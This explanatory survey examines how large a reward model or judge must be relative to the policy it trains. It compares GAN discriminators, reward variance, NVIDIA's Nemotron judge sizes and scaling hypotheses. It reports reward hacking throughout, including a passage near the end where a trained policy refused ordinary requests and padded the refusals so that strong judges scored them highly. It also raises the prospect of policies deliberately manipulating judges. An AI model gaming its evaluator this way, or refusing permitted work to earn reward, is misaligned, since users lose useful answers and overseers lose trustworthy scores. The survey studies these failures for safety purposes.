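The training program can automatically label new images for the discriminator at every step, because each label depends only on whether the image is real or came from the generator. A reward model learns from people's preferences, and nobody has compared the new responses that a policy produces during training. Updating a reward model as often as a discriminator would therefore require a constant supply of new human comparisons.

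GAD avoids this problem by treating the teacher's responses as the real examples. But its discriminator measures resemblance to the teacher rather than quality, so it can penalize a student for giving an answer better than the teacher's. *Cooper* (2025) instead updates its reward model using rules that reliably identify correct answers, and reports less reward hacking. This works only for tasks whose answers a program can check.

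The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other can settle on shared errors. This can happen when they have no outside source of truth. In a GAN, the real images help prevent it.

Dou and colleagues made reward models more like discriminators by giving them a reference response to compare with each new one. They first trained the reward models to recognize whether two responses came from the same policy, then fine-tuned them on human rankings. Their 7-billion-parameter model predicted human preferences better than a 72-billion-parameter reward model, by 5.8 percentage points on average. The larger model scored responses without a reference, which may explain part of the difference.

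The reward models also improved a 32-billion-parameter policy from 64.5 to 70.5 on average across 20 benchmarks. The largest reward model had 7 billion parameters, so the critic was at most 0.22 times the size of the policy. Access to a good example can therefore compensate for a smaller critic.

### Pretraining and KL limits

A GAN generator usually starts from random weights, while a policy starts as a competent language model. A KL penalty or a short training run keeps the policy near that starting point, where the reward model's training data is most relevant. A frozen reward model can be good enough in this small region even if it would fail elsewhere.

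Pretraining also changes the problem of perfect separation. Real and generated images lie in thin regions that barely overlap, but a language model gives every possible response a nonzero probability, so the ideal score for telling teacher from student is finite.

In defense of the analogy, a discriminator may still separate two language models too easily in practice. Chi and colleagues found evidence of this when they removed parts of the initial training. When the 7-billion-parameter student skipped its initial imitation of the teacher, its final score fell from 50.8 to 49.7, which they attribute to the discriminator easily telling the student from the teacher. When the discriminator skipped its initial training, the score fell to 49.0, slightly below the result of imitation alone. The discriminator and student were the same size in every run, so the balance between them depended on how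 much each had trained.

### Whether a reward model can be too strong

A discriminator can be too strong for its generator to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a related problem in reward models. Even when a reward model ranks every response correctly, the policy can still learn slowly if its likely responses all receive similar scores.

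Their measure is reward variance, the variance of the scores across a policy's responses to one prompt. Its effect follows from the gradient of the expected reward:

gradient = E[(r − mean reward) · ∇log π]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the length of this gradient is at most

√Var(r) · √E[‖∇log π‖²]

As the variance approaches zero, so does the gradient. Razin and colleagues also proved that the gradient can't recover quickly during training. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the average variance to the power −1/3, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower bound is ten times as long.

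They tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with a strong reward model providing the gold rewards. They trained proxies on different mixtures of responses from the policy and from other models. They also made a perfectly accurate proxy with low variance by shrinking the differences between gold rewards while preserving their order. The table shows two of the trained proxies, this low-variance proxy and the gold reward.

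| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy trained on other responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward with smaller differences | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The low-variance proxy raised the gold reward more slowly than less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on a proxy could raise the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself, but with a proxy the gold reward levelled off sooner and could then fall. Razin and colleagues stress that accuracy still matters, because a more accurate reward model is usually harder to exploit.

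The reward model result resembles the vanishing gradient in GANs because in both cases the critic barely distinguishes between the optimized model's own outputs. But in a GAN this follows from the discriminator's task, since a perfect discriminator has to give every generated image a low score. A perfect reward model has to rank the policy's responses against one another, which it can do with large or small differences in score.

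Some methods also avoid the problem. Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n sampling, which uses only the ranking of responses. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which should undo a uniform reduction in the differences between scores. The division can't help when a judge gives every response in the group the same verdict, because all the advantages are zero.

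Low variance in the discriminator's scores for the student's responses could help explain why a larger discriminator didn't improve GAD. The discriminator is trained to separate the teacher's responses from the student's, not to separate the student's responses from one another. A larger discriminator might therefore do its training task well and still give the student's responses similar scores. This is a conjecture, and it would be as much about the discriminator's training task as about its size.

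Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Suppose a reward model gives a high score to one excellent response and the same low score to all others. A policy that sometimes produces that response can learn quickly, while one that almost never does gets no useful signal. When Razin and colleagues paired several policies with four public reward models, the best reward model differed between policies. The reward model with the highest variance raised the proxy reward most for every policy, but it was too inaccurate to raise the gold reward most. A critic may therefore have to suit its policy, but neither the theory nor these experiments give a size ratio that would ensure this.

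## What the accounts predict for judges of the largest models

Most experiments on judge and policy size used policies with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Developers now train policies with hundreds of billions. The constant-ratio claim, the judge account and the gap account differ on how large a judge such a policy needs.

### Disclosed pairs of judges and policies

OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT policy. NVIDIA's recent technical reports describe much larger critics. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the company trained a judge from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion total and 22 billion active parameters. The judge reads a conversation and two possible replies, reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of each, then scores both for helpfulness and ranks them. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA started from the same Qwen3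 model but also trained the judge to apply written principles, which helped the developers steer the policy on topics such as safety.

For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA built the judge from Ultra itself. The judge scored a "chat teacher", a model specialized in conversation that the final version of Ultra then learned from. If the chat teacher started from an Ultra checkpoint, as several other teachers did, the judge-to-teacher size ratio was 1.

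| Policy | Policy parameters, total (active) | Judge parameters, total (active) | Ratio by total | Ratio by active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, largest version | 175 billion (all) | 6 billion (all) | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 30 billion (3 billion) | 235 billion (22 billion) | 7.8 | 7.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion (12 billion) | 235 billion (22 billion) | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion (55 billion) | 550 billion (55 billion) | About 1 | About 1 |

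From Nano to Ultra, the policy grew about 18-fold and the judge 2.3-fold, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.3. This exponent describes the judges NVIDIA chose, which may have been larger than its policies needed, because smaller judges might also have worked.

The size ratios don't account for how often the judge runs. Nano produced 16 responses to each prompt, and the judge compared each response only with the next one in a circle, making 16 comparisons. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a judge based on the same Qwen3 model that compared every possible pair. With 16 responses, that would take 120 comparisons, or 7.5 times as many at the same size ratio.

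NVIDIA's reason for building the Ultra judge supports a γ above zero. Its developers observed that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, especially when that model was smaller or less capable. Judges that reasoned reduced the problem, but substantial failures remained. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Mahmoud and colleagues saw this effect of policy size, but their policies were far smaller. However, NVIDIA's general observation comes from developing a series of models that differed in much more than size. The company also increased both the judge's size and its training data, so either change could account for any improvement.

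### When the policy is the largest model

A developer's largest model has no larger model to judge it, so the ratio of judge size to model size is at most about 1. NVIDIA could use a Qwen3 model to judge Nano and Super because that model was larger than both. NVIDIA had less to gain from using it to judge Ultra, which is more than twice the Qwen3 model's size.

The developer could train a larger model just to serve as the judge, but this would take far more compute than training the policy did. Under the usual rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, so the compute for initial training grows with the square of model size. A judge ten times as large as the policy would take about 100 times as much compute to train. The judge would then be the developer's largest model, and it would need its own judge to learn from feedback in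 the same way.

Whether a judge of the policy's own size is good enough depends on γ. In the family M(N) = c · N^γ, it is good enough when

c · N^(γ − 1) ≤ 1

If γ is below 1, the left side falls as N grows, so policies above a certain size don't need a judge larger than themselves. If γ is above 1, the left side rises, so a developer who doesn't need a larger judge today will eventually need one as N grows. If γ equals 1, the left side is constant, so policies of every size need a larger judge if the required ratio exceeds 1 and otherwise don't.

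### A policy that grows tenfold

Suppose a policy with 50 billion parameters needs a judge with at least 100 billion to keep the gold reward from falling during training to a given KL distance. A developer then trains a policy with 500 billion parameters to the same KL distance. These numbers are invented, and every parameter is active in both models.

Under the constant-ratio claim, the new judge needs 1,000 billion parameters. If the requirement grows more slowly, with γ = 0.5, the judge grows by a factor of √10, to about 316 billion, and policies above 200 billion parameters don't need a judge larger than themselves.

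The judge account implies that the old 100-billion-parameter judge is still good enough if it grades the new policy's answers as well as it graded the old one's. It might not, because Wang's judges ranked the larger policy's answers less accurately. If γ = 0.25, as estimated earlier, the new judge would need about 180 billion parameters to keep the same AUC.

The gap account requires testing both models. Suppose the old policy solves 60% of a set of problems, the new one solves 80%, and the old judge had an AUC of 0.90. To keep the gap constant, the judge's odds must rise by the same factor as the policy's. The policy's odds rise from 1.5 to 4, a factor of 2.67, so the judge's odds must rise from 9 to 24, which is an AUC of 0.96. If a tenfold larger judge has three times the odds, the new judge needs about 780 billion parameters, which is less than proportional growth. If a tenfold larger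 judge has only twice the odds, the new judge needs about 2,600 billion, which is more than proportional growth.

| Hypothesis | Judge needed for the 500-billion policy (invented) | Would a 500-billion judge be enough? | Observation that would contradict the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant ratio of 2 | 1,000 billion | No | A judge of 500 billion keeps the gold reward from falling |
| Slower growth, γ = 0.5 | 316 billion | Yes | A judge of 200 billion is enough, or one of 500 billion fails |
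| Judge account, γ = 0 | 100 billion | Yes | The larger policy exploits an equally accurate judge sooner or more deeply |
| Gap account | 780 to 2,600 billion | No | Pairs with the same gap differ greatly in how far the policy exploits the judge |

A developer with no model larger than 500 billion parameters could still refute this version of the constant-ratio claim by showing that the policy's own starting model can judge the policy successfully. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the constant-ratio claim and the gap account both predict it.

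Wang's crossed design produced evidence against the gap account at small scale, but a newer experiment gives it some support. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, a fuller version of the 2025 creative-writing study, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before choosing between two stories. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes. Measured by the gold judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of the 460 training steps, the 4-billion policy around step 320, and the 8-billion policy around step 130.

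The earlier peak could mean that larger policies find the judge's weaknesses sooner, as the gap account predicts, or just that they learn more in each step. The researchers didn't establish which explanation is right. The pattern also depended on the judge. When the 4-billion-parameter judge chose without reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter policy didn't peak until step 450.

In the same experiment, very different ratios of judge size to policy size also produced similar ratings. An 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter judge, a ratio of 0.5, reached a gold rating of 1,645 Elo, averaged over its best five checkpoints. A 4-billion policy with a 14-billion judge, a ratio of 3.5, reached 1,630.

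For judges that didn't reason, Raychev and colleagues fitted a formula in which doubling the judge's size adds 136 Elo points and doubling the policy's size adds 176. Like the formula for dividing a GAN's budget, this one gives the same best ratio of judge size to policy size at every budget. The ratio here is 136/176, or about 0.8, if a parameter takes the same compute in both models. It is constant because of the equation's form, though, and the researchers caution against using their fit to divide a compute budget.

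### Reasoning in place of parameters

If the judge can't be larger than the policy, a developer can let it reason for longer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, with GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge. They trained Qwen3 judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict the gold judge's 0-to-9 scores. Some judges gave a score immediately. Others first learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning, then were trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers used these judges to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, for up to 1,200 steps.

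All the policies trained against judges that didn't reason eventually exploited them. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained with, while their gold scores fell. Larger judges raised the peak gold score and delayed the fall, but even a judge of 14 billion parameters, 1.75 times the size of the largest policy, didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty.

The gold scores kept rising when policies trained against judges that had learned the gold judge's reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter Llama policy did well with a 4-billion-parameter judge, half its size. The table shows how closely some of the judges agreed with the gold judge before policy training (100 is perfect agreement) and how the gold scores then changed.

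| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with marking criteria | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Rises, then falls |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

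Neither size nor agreement explains these results. The 4-billion-parameter judge had the lowest agreement of the five in the table, yet policies trained against it got better gold scores than those trained against the 14-billion judge, which had the highest agreement. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a 72-billion-parameter reward model, also warns that a higher score on reward model benchmarks doesn't necessarily lead to a better policy. This is a problem for the judge account because a developer needs a way to measure a judge's quality before training a policy against it.

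Liu and colleagues also trained versions of the 8-billion judge that wrote an average of 43, 200 or 982 tokens before each score. Agreement with the gold judge rose with the amount of reasoning, from 79.9 to 86.0 to 89.3, and policies most severely exploited the version that wrote the least. A 4-billion judge that wrote 982 tokens would use as much compute as the 14-billion judge without reasoning when grading a text of about 390 tokens, and more when grading a shorter one, so the smaller judge saves memory but not necessarily compute.

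The high gold scores were misleading. Liu and colleagues read about 100 of the Llama policy's responses and found that it consistently refused ordinary requests and added text to make the refusal look correct. These responses fooled the gold judge, which has about 15 times as many total parameters as the policy, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the pattern. They also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge in the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. GPT-4.1 judged that the policy beat the baseline model in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons, but the policy scored only 39% on the benchmark's hard prompts.

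A small judge that learns a larger model's reasoning can train a policy to score well with the larger model, but it seems to pass on the larger model's blind spots. In this experiment, the proxy and gold rewards both rose while the responses became useless. A judge with far more total parameters than the policy can therefore reward useless responses, even when the policy never trained directly against it. GPT-OSS-120B has no such advantage in active parameters, because it uses only about 5 billion per token.

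Raychev and colleagues found that reasoning usually made judges worse at training policies. Their reasoning judges were more accurate on held-out stories at every size, but judges that answered directly produced policies with higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight settings. The average difference was 126 Elo, equivalent to winning about two-thirds of comparisons. Training a reasoning judge for longer could also lead to worse policies. One checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later checkpoint with 82.3%.

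The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. Raychev and colleagues taught their judges to reason by reinforcement learning alone, and judges trained that way also failed in Liu and colleagues' experiment. In both experiments, the judges that did best by the gold judge's verdicts worked the same way as the gold judge, which reasons before scoring in Liu and colleagues' experiment and answers directly in Raychev and colleagues'. Judges that resemble the gold judge may share its preferences, which would give them an advantage.

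Raychev and colleagues checked their result with a different judge, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It chose the policy trained without a reasoning judge in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to even to confirm the advantage. Their experiment also showed that a policy can get high gold ratings despite a loss of variety. In one setting, 94% of the best-rated policy's stories began with the same line.

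Turning off a judge's reasoning sped up exploitation in Kenton and colleagues' maths experiment, so reasoning probably helps on problems where a judge can check the steps. Neither of the newer experiments shows how many judge parameters a given amount of reasoning can replace when the policy has hundreds of billions of parameters.

### Other ways to strengthen a judge

Developers can score some tasks without relying on a judge's opinion. NVIDIA trained Nano on competition maths problems, on programs that had to pass unit tests, and on office tasks where software compared the final state of a database with the correct one. Critic size is irrelevant to these rewards. When an answer can take many forms, a judge with a reference answer only has to recognize whether the model's answer matches it, which is often easier than solving the problem.

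Human annotations can help a judge in a similar way. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) tested judges on whether a response reveals private information it should have withheld. Untrained models predicted people's preferences in 43–52% of comparisons, and using one directly as the judge made the policy worse. When the same untrained model was given people's annotations for each prompt, it became the most effective source of reward in the study, ahead of judges trained for the task. This didn't require a larger model, but it did require human annotations for every training prompt.

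Marking criteria, or rubrics, did less to prevent exploitation. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, giving an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge criteria written by the gold judge raised its agreement with the gold judge from 41.7 to 60.9. A judge trained with the criteria reached 89.7, but policies still exploited it. Criteria can also be incomplete, as Mahmoud and colleagues found with medical answers.

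A developer could also combine several judges. If three judges each accept 10% of bad responses and make their mistakes independently, a majority accepts only 2.8%, compared with 10% if they all make the same mistakes. Copies of the policy's starting model are likely to share many errors, so combining them would raise the total parameter count without adding much protection. Judges from different developers may be more independent, but the responses that fooled GPT-OSS-120B also fooled GPT-4.1, a model from the same developer, even with a different benchmark and grading method.

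Retraining the judge on the policy's new responses can also help without enlarging the judge, and so can adding a round of debate, as Kenton and colleagues did. The Ultra judge can be updated without retraining. NVIDIA trained the chat teacher in several rounds, looked for weaknesses after each one, and could give the judge new principles for the next round.

### How far the experiments extend

The experiments that varied both sizes and tracked a gold score through training used policies of at most 8 billion parameters. Ultra has 69 times as many. Over that range, the required judge stays the same size if γ is 0, grows about 8-fold if γ is 0.5, and grows 69-fold if γ is 1. The small experiments can't estimate γ precisely enough to choose among these predictions, and they covered a much narrower range of policy sizes than a developer would have to extrapolate across.

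γ might also change with scale. The policies in these experiments stumbled on a judge's mistakes by trial and error. A policy capable of deliberate manipulation, the case in which Gao and colleagues expected their own laws to fail, could look for mistakes directly. It might then find some that no smaller policy had ever produced, however smooth the trend among the smaller policies had been.

Liu and colleagues saw a sudden change within a single run, with no sign that the policy understood what it was doing. Gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster, probably because the policy had found its winning strategy. A run that stopped at step 500 would have given little warning. Testing a judge on a smaller policy, or over a shorter run, could miss such a failure even if the judge's average accuracy stayed the same.

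Without a larger model, overoptimization is also harder to detect. The experiments measured it with an answer key or a gold judge larger than the policy. For a developer's largest model, no larger gold judge exists, and one of the same size may miss the same faults as the training judge. Liu and colleagues easily found the problem by reading the responses, because the policy was refusing to write essays. A subtle error in a long proof or a large program would take an expert much longer to find.
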